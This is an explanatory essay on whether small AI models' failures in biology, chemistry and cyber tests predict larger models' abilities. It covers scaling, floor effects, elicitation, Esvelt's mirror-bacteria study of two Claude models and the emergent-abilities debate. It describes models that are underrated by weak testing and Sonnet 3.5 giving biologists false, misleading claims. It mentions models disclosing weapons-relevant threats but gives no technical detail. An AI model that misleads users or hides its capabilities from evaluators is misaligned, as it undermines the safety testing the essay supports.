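# What smaller AI models' failures in hazardous domains say about larger models

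## What a small model's failure can mean

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release. The tests focus on hazardous domains, chiefly biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, where a model's help could contribute to mass harm. Many developers build models of several sizes. Small models are cheaper and quicker to train, so developers may have test results for a weak model well before they have them for a strong one.

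Suppose a developer asks a small model to reason about a new biological threat, and the model makes no progress. The developer is also training a larger model and has to decide how tightly to secure it and what safeguards to build for it. The small model's failure is part of the evidence for that decision.

The value of a small model's failure as evidence about a larger model depends on why the small model failed. The ability may appear only in larger models. It may already be improving in the small model, but the test is too coarse to detect it. The testers may not have prompted the model well enough to elicit it. Or the model may lack some knowledge or training that has nothing to do with its size. Each explanation leads to a different expectation for the larger model, and one failed test will rarely show which is right.

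### Size, compute and tier

A language model's "size" normally means its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers usually measure scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust them. Size and compute tend to rise together, but not always. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher but used about the same training compute.

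Outsiders mostly lack the first of these numbers for the leading models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for their most resource-intensive systems, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Six of the thirteen companies that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored zero on basic information about their models, which includes size. Companies also disclose little about training compute, but Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can estimate it independently.

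Companies do publish a model's name and price. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name, and a model's tier is its place in that family by price and ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three tiers, with Sol at $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, Terra at $2.50 and Luna at $1. The announcement says these prices are for "three model sizes" but doesn't give the sizes. So when people compare a "smaller" model with a "larger" one today, they are very often comparing a cheaper tier with a more expensive one.

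Tier is only a rough guide to a model's capability because it ranks models only within a generation. Terra, the middle tier, performed about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. A tier name can also refer to more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna while some of its products still used the July versions, so it had to distinguish them by month.

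### Abilities that need scale

An old but clear example of a failure that went away with more scale comes from Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than that even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design was the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. But Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM scored well above chance while keeping GPT-3's general design. The PaLM version that did so had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as Chinchilla.

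Why should size matter in this way, if a small model could simply train for longer? Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs. A model's average error in predicting text, its loss, roughly follows

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. Give a small model unlimited data and the last term shrinks to nothing, but A/N^α remains. If a larger model on an ordinary budget gets below that remainder, it has learned some part of the data that the small model would never reach. If it does not, the small model was merely undertrained and can catch up. The argument is suggestive only, since, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the formula need not hold in the limit.

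Huang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Each batch of training text shifts the model's parameters a little. In a small model, the common tasks compete for all the parameters, so batches of common text undo whatever the model learns from a rare task before that task appears again. Once a larger model has learned the common tasks, they stop shifting its parameters, and what it learns from the rare task accumulates. To test this, they trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added two invented tasks at controlled rates, from roughly a thousand examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks. Spacing the same number of examples further apart also made learning worse, as the mechanism implies.

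Specialist knowledge about dangerous biology is presumably rare in general training text, so this account could well apply to hazardous domains. However, the invented tasks were tiny, and the largest of these models is far smaller than a leading one. If the account does apply, a small model's failure is no reassurance, because a larger model may still succeed. The small model's score stays at the floor, so it can't be used to estimate how much larger a model must be to succeed.

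### Growth that the test does not register

On a harmless four-choice test of 100 questions, someone who guesses every answer will get about 25 right, which is the chance level. A guesser will get 28 or more right in over a quarter of attempts, so nobody can tell a score of 28 from guessing. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only from about 33 right answers, a score that a guesser reaches in less than one attempt in twenty. If a model knew just enough to average 28 in every hundred, reliably detecting that knowledge would take a test of well over a thousand questions. On tasks without answer options, such as writing a program that works, the lowest score is zero, and the same problem arises at that score.

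The floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak models all score near zero or chance, which hides the differences between them. Three models of increasing size might score 24, 27 and 26 even though their grasp of the subject improves steadily. Wei and colleagues similarly found that on six tasks, the models' error in predicting the correct answer fell with size even among small models whose scores stayed close to random. But they could not use the falling error to predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

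More recent work has had more success by making the test easier in measured steps. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the worked solution to school mathematics problems. Without help, the models in their main series scored near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. With a random half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with scale. In another version, a stronger model that had the solution influenced the weak model's choice of words. The researchers then used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while the standard method missed by 13.

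If a failure is of this sort, the larger model should continue a trend that has already begun, and better measurement of small models can reveal that trend early. But the method needs problems with verified solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not try it on safety tests. It also needs repeated training runs. When they used only the series' original runs, usually one per scale, their average forecast error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

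### Elicitation and uplift

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. It includes the wording of the question, worked examples, tools, extra training and time to reason. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, but a test may count the refusal as a failure. Developers accept that tests can underestimate a model's abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, company policies share an intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model".

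The way a model is tested can greatly affect its results, and sometimes the effect depends on the model's size. Testers now routinely ask models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, this beat ordinary questioning only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who saw no gain in a small model and therefore didn't try the method on a larger one would have underrated the larger model. Time to reason also matters. OpenAI reported that Sol, Terra and Luna all did much better on a cybersecurity test as it raised their reasoning effort.

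Extra effort by testers does not always uncover a hidden ability. On Word in Context, GPT-3's accuracy rose to about 55% when they gave it several worked examples instead of one, but the gain did not hold on the official test set.

If the small model failed because of poor elicitation, it may already have the ability, and the developer should expect at least as much from the larger model. The developer should also distrust a similar failure by the larger model, since the same weak questioning could produce the same low score, and the two results together could be mistaken for evidence that neither model has the ability.

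Uplift, unlike elicitation, is about a model's users. It is how much better people do a task with the model than with other sources alone, so measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. A model can pass a difficult exam and provide no uplift, because a textbook would have helped the same people equally well. In an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the philosopher Alex John London wrote that recent findings gave models only a marginal advantage over information already on the internet for developing biological or chemical agents. That judgment applied to the models of the time, and it is a different kind of evidence from a test score. A small model's failure on a question set does not measure uplift.

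### Missing knowledge or training

Some failures have little to do with size. On 14 tasks from a large public collection, two models with 137 and 175 billion parameters scored near random, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, trained with less compute, scored above random. Wei and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be PaLM's training data, which included more computer code and more languages than that of one of the other models. At the time, nobody had run the expensive experiment that would separate the causes. Similarly, an early study found that a certain kind of extra training improved instruction following only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion.

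In a newer comparison with a much larger size gap, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, on several tests. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. However, "comparable" overstates OLMo's performance in at least one subject. On a 2025 mathematics contest, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, the lowest of the models Stanford HAI charted, most of which scored above 91%.

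The experiment with invented tasks is evidence that size matters, but it also gives some evidence that a small model may fail because it saw too few examples. Models of a given size learned a task better when examples of it appeared more often, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples may be a more efficient way to teach a task than adding parameters. In hazardous domains, the lack of examples may even be deliberate, since developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data.

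When a small model fails because it lacked the relevant training, size alone predicts little about whether other models will fail. A larger model trained on the same data may fail too, while a later model no bigger than the first may succeed if it is trained on different data or in a different way. A developer that monitors only its largest model could miss the smaller model's success.

These explanations can all be true at once. A small model might have seen few relevant examples, made poor use of them, and then faced a test that doesn't measure partial progress. Even a confident diagnosis can easily be wrong. GPT-3's developers blamed the model's design for its failure on Word in Context, but a larger model with much the same design passed.

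### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who discuss these failures often say that a model has, or has not, "crossed a threshold". The word covers three different things.

One is a jump in ability, where the larger model can do something internally that the smaller one could not, such as represent how a biochemical process works and reason from it. London distinguishes this from the looser sense of "ability", which is a task people can use the system to perform. He notes that "emergent" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean newly existing or merely hard to predict. He thinks the difference matters a great deal for biosecurity, because a system that recombines its training data presents a familiar kind of risk, while one with new internal capacities might do things nobody had thought to prepare for.

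Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and identify them by scores that stay near random and then climb as models get larger. Such a climb may reflect a real change in the model or come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, summarizes the objection that all-or-nothing scores show sharp jumps where finer measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, change smoothly.

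The remaining sense is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and the more severe Critical. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Sol as High in cybersecurity, and it had already judged that the model did not reach Critical. A model can cross a threshold without a sudden jump in ability, because even if an ability grows smoothly from one model to the next, some model will be the first to cross. A real jump could also take place entirely below or entirely above the threshold. The stages that the biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed in March 2025 classify models differently, by how much a user must already know before the model reveals a threat.

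## The mirror bacteria test of two Claude models

Esvelt's stages come from one small experiment on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, wanted to find out whether a model could help an expert discover a way of causing mass harm that nobody had yet made public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

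### A threat that was not yet public

Many tests of dangerous knowledge use documented dangers, so a model may pass by recalling what it read in training. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model could come up with something new. Testing for new ideas is harder because there are hardly any usable test cases. Esvelt says a good one needs a problem that takes world-class expertise, clear criteria for marking the answers, and a threat that a researcher can safely disclose. Secret threats are usually unsafe to disclose, and public ones are unsuitable because the models may have read about them.

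For a short time in late 2024, Esvelt had a case that met all these conditions. Esvelt, who works at the MIT Media Lab, co-wrote a 299-page technical report on mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet created. Scientists have warned that mirror life could pose catastrophic risks to human health and ecosystems (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). He ran his experiment before the technical report came out on 12 December 2024, so neither model could have learned its conclusions in training. He could mark the models' answers against the report, and it would soon be published, making it safe to describe the test.

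Some related material was already public, including a 2010 WIRED article that touched on the subject and a Wikipedia entry on mirror life. Esvelt thought Sonnet might have picked up one correct point from the WIRED article. But the models could not have read the report's argument, which went against what most specialists would have guessed. Esvelt writes that all 43 people who wrote the report and a companion article in *Science* were skeptical at first (elsewhere in the study he says "most" of the report's authors), and that many changed their minds only after a long investigation.

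Their early skepticism makes the test hard because language models learn from what people have written. A model that repeated the usual expert opinion would have given the wrong answer, so to do well, a model had to reason its way to a different conclusion.

### Twelve biologists and one author of the report

This part of the experiment was a small uplift study of twelve people who had graduate training in biology and didn't know about the technical report. Esvelt randomly assigned ten of them to have access to Sonnet 3.5 and ordinary web search, and two to have web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released mirror bacteria, and to explain why.

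Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and Haiku himself to see the best the models could do. He acted as what he calls a threat-aware expert, a specialist who already knows the threat and questions the model while trying not to give it away. He limited himself to 15 minutes with each model as a handicap, then submitted the model's own summary of the conversation for grading.

These conversations tested elicitation, so a success in them shows less than a success by the participants would. If a model reasons correctly for someone who already knows the answer, it can produce the reasoning, but other people might not be able to get that reasoning from it or recognize it among the model's mistakes.

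### Sonnet as grader

Sonnet 3.5 also did the grading, in two passes. In the first, it copied out the phrases in each text that described a relevant mechanism, leaving out general discussion and anything else that might distract a grader. In the second, five separate copies of Sonnet scored those phrases against a rubric that Esvelt had drawn from the technical report. The rubric gave up to 100 points for accurate predictions and correct explanations. He put the WIRED article through the same process to find out how many points someone could earn from easily available public information.

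| Text graded | Time allowed | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of ten biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 1 hour | 28.5 (average) |
| Answers of two biologists with web search alone | 1 hour | 43.5 (average) |
| WIRED article from 2010 | – | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5's summary after Esvelt's questioning | 15 minutes | 80.2 |
| Haiku 3.5's summary after Esvelt's questioning | 15 minutes | 5 |

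Sonnet graded its own summary and gave it the highest mark. A model may favor text that resembles its own, and the first pass would not have removed that resemblance, because the instructions told Sonnet to copy phrases word for word. Averaging over five graders reduces random variation, but all five were copies of one model and are likely to share the same biases. There were no human graders who could have caught such a bias.

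But grading was much easier than answering. The graders only had to compare each text with a rubric based on the technical report, so Sonnet could plausibly grade answers that it would not have produced unaided. Favoritism is also a poor explanation for the 75-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku. Their summaries reached opposite conclusions about whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous, and Haiku's contradicted the report. A human grader would surely have ranked them in the same order.

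The gap between Sonnet's summary and the participants' answers is harder to interpret. The participants answered a set of questions after an hour of research, while Sonnet's text was a model's summary of a conversation. Sonnet's first pass picked out every relevant mechanism it could find, so a text that covered many points probably had an advantage over one that argued a few of them well. Some of the difference between 80.2 and 28.5 may therefore come from the form of the text.

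### The same model with different questioners

The participants who had Sonnet scored 15 points lower on average than those who did not. Esvelt found no statistically significant difference, but he was unlikely to find one with only two people in one group. Assuming scores varied equally in both groups, a 15-point gap would have been significant on his test only if individual scores typically fell within about three points of their group's average. The comparison therefore can't establish that Sonnet made people worse at the task, or that it made no difference.

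The WIRED article is a more useful baseline. A participant who found the article and submitted it as their answer would have scored 36, more than the average participant scored with help from a leading AI model. The best answer came from a participant who used both the article and the Wikipedia entry.

Esvelt thinks the scores were low because Sonnet misled people. It often made a false claim that pointed away from the threat, and the biologists largely accepted its first answers. When he questioned Sonnet himself, he kept asking it to elaborate and reconsider, whether its answers were right or wrong, and it reached most of the report's conclusions. He thinks his score almost certainly also benefited from his ability to avoid the tangents that distracted the participants.

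Sonnet thus scored about 80 or contributed to scores of about 28, depending on who questioned it. The trial with ordinary experts elicited its abilities poorly, so if Anthropic had run only that trial, it would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that Sonnet could not reason about this threat. Even the best-informed questioner got almost nothing from Haiku.

### The four stages

Esvelt turned these results into a four-stage scheme. In the table, "yes" means that the type of user in the column heading may get the threat from a model at that stage.

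| Stage | Expert who already knows the threat | Expert who does not know it | Unskilled user | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Haiku 3.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Sonnet 3.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

A model at Stage 2 does not yet pose much danger, because only people who already know the threat can get it from the model. At Stage 3, a biologist working on weapons could learn something new, and at Stage 4 almost anyone could. Esvelt's case for early warning relies on this order. If models become useful to threat-aware experts before they become useful to anyone else, a developer can have such experts question each new model. When an expert first gets the threat from a model, the developer learns that the ability exists and has some time to build safeguards before a later model reveals it to people who didn't already know.

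In this scheme, a model's success triggers the warning. A Stage 1 result like Haiku 3.5's shows only that Haiku hasn't triggered it, and Sonnet 3.5 already had. Although the two models belong to the same generation, a developer who had tested Haiku and assumed that the larger Sonnet was only somewhat better would have badly underestimated Sonnet.

For the same reason, the study is weaker evidence about progress over time than the word "stages" suggests. Esvelt compared two models of one generation rather than following successive models from one stage to the next, and he had no example of a model at Stage 3 or 4. Some of the scheme's squares also went untested, since no participant used Haiku and no unskilled person used either model. People who know less than Esvelt would presumably have done no better than he did, but the study did not test this.

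The study also does not give the models' sizes. Esvelt's (2025) slides for California lawmakers, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, label Haiku "small" and Sonnet "large", but the comparison is between model tiers. The models may have differed in their training data or later training as well as in size, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

### Haiku's mistake

Haiku's low score was based on a false claim that would have ruled out the threat if it were true. Haiku did not retract the claim even when Esvelt repeatedly asked it to explain and give examples.

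The rubric gave credit for partial answers, so a model that grasped a fifth of the problem could have scored about 20. But the points depended on one another. A model that concludes a threat cannot arise is unlikely to work out how the threat would develop, so it loses most of the available points together. The 75-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet might therefore reflect a single fact that only one of them got right. If so, the scores could hide gradual gains, a possibility that machine learning researchers have debated at length.

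Haiku's failure to revise its claim looks like a weakness in reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge, or at least a weakness in checking an early conclusion against everything else the model has learned. Sonnet also made false claims to the participants that would have led them away from the threat, but it got past such mistakes when Esvelt questioned it, so starting from a misconception was evidently not enough to make a model fail.

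But to notice such an error, a model needs facts that conflict with it, and Sonnet may have had facts that Haiku lacked. This would fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that small models fail to retain rare material that larger models learn, although their experiment used far simpler tasks. Alternatively, Haiku may just have been less likely to change its answer when a user kept questioning it, which also depends on how developers train a model.

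Esvelt could have corrected the mistake and seen how Haiku reasoned from there, but that would have given away part of the answer, which a threat-aware expert is supposed to avoid. His results therefore leave all these explanations open. If Haiku failed because it lacked a fact, that tells us little about how other small models would do, whereas an inability to carry out the reasoning would be better evidence that the task needs a more capable model. Esvelt labels Stage 1 of his scheme "Cannot reason about the threat", which assumes that the model was unable to do the reasoning. It would be more cautious to say that the model did not reason correctly about the threat in one conversation.

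### One conversation with each model

Esvelt also acknowledges that an expert who knows the answer may give hints without meaning to. He tried to avoid saying anything that would earn points on the rubric, but a questioner's choice of what to pursue still reveals something, and asking a model to reconsider may suggest that it was wrong. He tried to guard against this by asking for reconsideration of correct answers too, but he writes that he cannot be confident both models received equivalent help.

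It would have been difficult for anyone to give both models equal help, because each question in a live conversation depends on the last reply. The expert can follow up when a model offers several promising ideas, but not when it keeps returning to the same mistaken claim. Small early differences could therefore become large by the end. Esvelt also knew which model he was talking to and which points would earn marks.

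Hints threaten the study's conclusion about Sonnet's ability more than its conclusion about Haiku's failure. If Esvelt unknowingly helped both models, then Sonnet's 80.2 is too high, and it may have needed more help from him than Stage 2 implies. Haiku's failure would be more striking, because it failed despite the help. If he helped mainly Sonnet, however, the gap between the models shrinks by an unknown amount.

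Repeating the conversations would have shown how much the results depended on chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and Esvelt describes disclosure as a matter of probability. A model that reveals a threat in one conversation out of ten would usually appear to be at Stage 1 if an expert tried it once. Esvelt submitted one summary for each model, so the results don't show whether a model never succeeds or only rarely does. An attacker could keep trying, and Esvelt notes that real attackers may be more persistent than his participants were in an hour.

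He calls the experiment a case study with "suggestive, not definitive" findings. He also discloses that he co-founded SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and previously worked with Anthropic on evaluations through MIT.

### Gradients, other threats and skipped stages

Esvelt presumes that models' abilities lie on a gradient rather than in four distinct stages, because users' skills vary continuously and so does the chance that a model will reveal something. The line between Stages 2 and 3, for example, depends on how skilled the experts are, how long they have and how many of them try. Ten biologists failed with Sonnet in an hour, but a hundred biologists with a month each might have included a few who succeeded. The stages are best understood as convenient divisions of this gradient, based on the kinds of people a developer worries about.

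He also expects a model's stage to differ from one threat to another. Mirror bacteria were an unusually demanding test because a model had to combine several fields of science and reach a conclusion that specialists initially rejected. Another threat might depend less on these abilities and more on others, so a model at Stage 1 for mirror bacteria could be at Stage 3 for a threat that suits it better. A developer can therefore infer little about untested threats from a small model's failure on one threat, even if the test was well run.

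The early-warning argument is weakest on timing. Esvelt accepts that nobody can say how much improvement it takes to move from one stage to the next, and that a model could go from Stage 1 to Stage 3, or from Stage 2 to Stage 4, in a single generation. The warning would then come at the same time as the danger. A developer could still test the new model and add safeguards before releasing it, but would lose the extra time the scheme is meant to provide.

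A stronger version of the argument would need evidence that models usually spend some time at Stage 2. Sonnet 3.5 shows that a model can be at that stage for at least one threat, but not that the next model will be there too, or how long developers will have before they build one that isn't.

### Tests since the report came out

Nobody can now repeat the experiment under its original conditions, because the technical report has been public since December 2024 and Esvelt's study, with the questions and the rubric, since March 2025. Any model trained after those dates may have been trained on all of this material. If such a model explained the threat to a biologist today, the score would not show whether it had worked out the argument or reproduced it from training data. Success would also no longer imply much extra danger from the model, since the biologist could read the report. Failure would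 be more informative than before, because a model that could not explain a published argument would probably struggle to find an unpublished one.

A test of newer models would thus need another privately known threat, and no published test of this kind appears to include both scores and a comparison of models. Esvelt mentions that a developer with advance warning of the mirror report had run an even smaller pilot, which suggested that another leading model also fell short of Stage 3. He does not name the company or give any figures.

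By May 2025 Esvelt thought he had seen a model go further. In his slides for the lawmakers, he describes work on a different threat with a leading model he does not name. The starting idea was his, but the model used a biological fact he did not know and made the threat considerably worse than he expected. He considered this the first time a language model had shown Stage 3 capabilities.

If he was right, a model had reached Stage 3 within about two months of the study's publication. But the case is an expert's account of his own experience, and the slides include no control group or score. It also can't be compared directly with the study's results, because both the threat and the model had changed. The unnamed model may have been more capable than Sonnet 3.5, or the new threat may have been easier to reason about. The case fits Esvelt's expectation that stages differ by threat. It also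 shows a gap in the method, since no expert could have tested for this threat in advance if the decisive insight came from the model.

He has kept probing leading chatbots since then, as Dance reports in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Those conversations may alert companies to particular dangers, but without a fixed rubric they cannot be used to rank models.

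Anthropic's tests for novel weapons are the nearest equivalent in 2026, although they use stand-in tasks rather than a secret threat. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make such weapons. It also reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 after expert teams found that the model judged novelty poorly.

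### Monitoring for privately known threats

Esvelt proposes that leading developers invite biologists who privately know of a possible threat to question new models in secure settings, so the developers can add safeguards before a model reveals the threat more widely. To make this practical on a larger scale, he suggests AI systems could hold the conversations and others could check the transcripts.

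He expects it to be hard to find enough experts for every new model and to keep their secrets safe. Developers are already short of expert judgment even when there is no secret to protect. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's verdict on that model but objected that it relied too heavily on subjective assessments by a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Few other threats are likely to come with as much preparation as mirror bacteria, where 43 specialists had spent a long time working out the right answer and one of them was free to test the models before anyone outside the group knew it.

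## The dispute over sudden jumps in test scores

The gap between Haiku's 5 and Sonnet's 80 comes from a single test of two models. Since 2022, machine learning researchers have looked for similar gaps across series of models, mostly on harmless tests such as arithmetic and school exams. They agree that scores on some tests stay at their lowest level through several model sizes and then climb steeply, but they disagree about whether the models themselves change so abruptly or the scoring only makes it look that way.

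### The curves of 2022

Wei and colleagues based their idea of emergent abilities on graphs that plot models' test scores against training compute on a scale of powers of ten. They picked out eight tests, with results from five model families, on which scores stay near chance as compute increases, then rise.

One of these tests mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and their scores began to rise only at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models began to rise at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.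 On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully on topics where false beliefs are common, only the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher beat chance.

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from smaller models' flat scores. They called tasks that every model still failed "prime candidates for future emergence" and warned that risks, including producing harmful content, might emerge in the same way.

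The specific thresholds in those graphs are now out of date. All the models date from 2022 or earlier, and Wei and colleagues expected better data and training to bring the same abilities to smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model in Esvelt's test, scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But researchers still argue about how to interpret a flat line followed by a rise.

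### One wrong token spoils the answer

In April 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score. They distinguished metrics that give credit only for complete success from continuous metrics, which also give credit for partial progress, and argued that the first kind can make steady improvement look sudden.

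Their argument starts from the assumption that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows. For illustration they used the formula

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. That probability is therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it rises smoothly toward 1 as N grows. Now suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model's errors are independent of one another, then

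whole-answer accuracy ≈ p(N)^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 per token gets three more tokens right in a ten-token answer, on average, but its whole-answer score rises by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 fixes half as many tokens and adds 49 points. One more point of per-token accuracy raises the whole-answer score by about 0.02 points near 0.50 and by about 6 points near 0.95. On a graph of whole-answer scores, the model family would appear to barely improve for a long time and then improve suddenly, even though each model was more accurate per token than the one before.

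A small test hides the early progress. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a 100-question test it will score zero nine times out of ten. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one right answer.

Gaps between the tested sizes add to the impression of a jump. Berti and colleagues describe an early result on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. They call the last step sudden, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in size, while the step before it covers only a doubling. If each answer consists of three digits that must all be right, those scores imply a per-digit accuracy of about 22%, then 43%, then 93%. Accuracy could have risen gradually between 13 and 175 billion parameters,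 where no model was tested.

### The same outputs under different metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, because outsiders could not query the other models with claimed emergent abilities. They had models of up to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The improvement was steady when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer.

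They also generated more test questions, enough to show that even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed also fit this pattern. GPT-3 scored well above chance on sums with three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but on sums with four or five digits only at 175 billion.

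Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The right answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They are right to warn that partial credit may not reflect partial competence. Still, a model that gets the last three digits right, including the carrying, has probably learned something about addition, and a score that counts only fully correct answers misses that.

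Berti and colleagues also object that a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% is still a big jump even if the small models scored slightly above zero. That is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues can accept it, because they agree that whole-answer accuracy rises steeply. They deny that the rise reflects an abrupt change in the model, and they argue that someone with a finer measurement could have predicted it.

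Their evidence from other model families is less direct. They examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that includes many of the claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed there came from just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often testers used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other metrics mostly showed no jump. They also point out that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some combinations may show a jump by chance.

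The number of jumps counted also depends on the threshold. For one of their counts, Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues report that this count required a score above 100. In their example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They suggest that emergence scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but that would still exclude their example.

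Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small image models whose error in reconstructing pictures fell steadily as the models got larger, then counted a picture as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language test.

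### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Errors that compound over a long answer cannot explain a jump in scores on a multiple-choice test. Wei and colleagues had already made this point in 2022, because many of their examples, including MMLU, were multiple-choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues offered a different explanation for the jumps on these tests, which is that the usual metric can hide gradual improvement. A model gets one point if it assigns the highest probability to the right option, and zero otherwise. The probability it assigns to the right option might rise from 10% to 30%, and it would still score zero if it gave another option 35%.

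The metric explains why progress on one question can be hidden, but it is a less convincing explanation for a jump in the score on a whole test. If models started choosing the right option at different sizes for different questions, the average score would rise gradually. For the average to jump, they have to start getting many questions right at about the same size, and the metric doesn't explain why they would.

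Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tests on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, using the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options. The jumps disappeared under this metric. A year later, another group applied the same metric to MMLU and came to the opposite conclusion.

### A tipping point in pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss measures how poorly a model predicts text during its main training. They made this change because a small model trained on a lot of text may have learned more than a large one trained on little.

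Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They gave each copy twelve tests, half in English and half in Chinese. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

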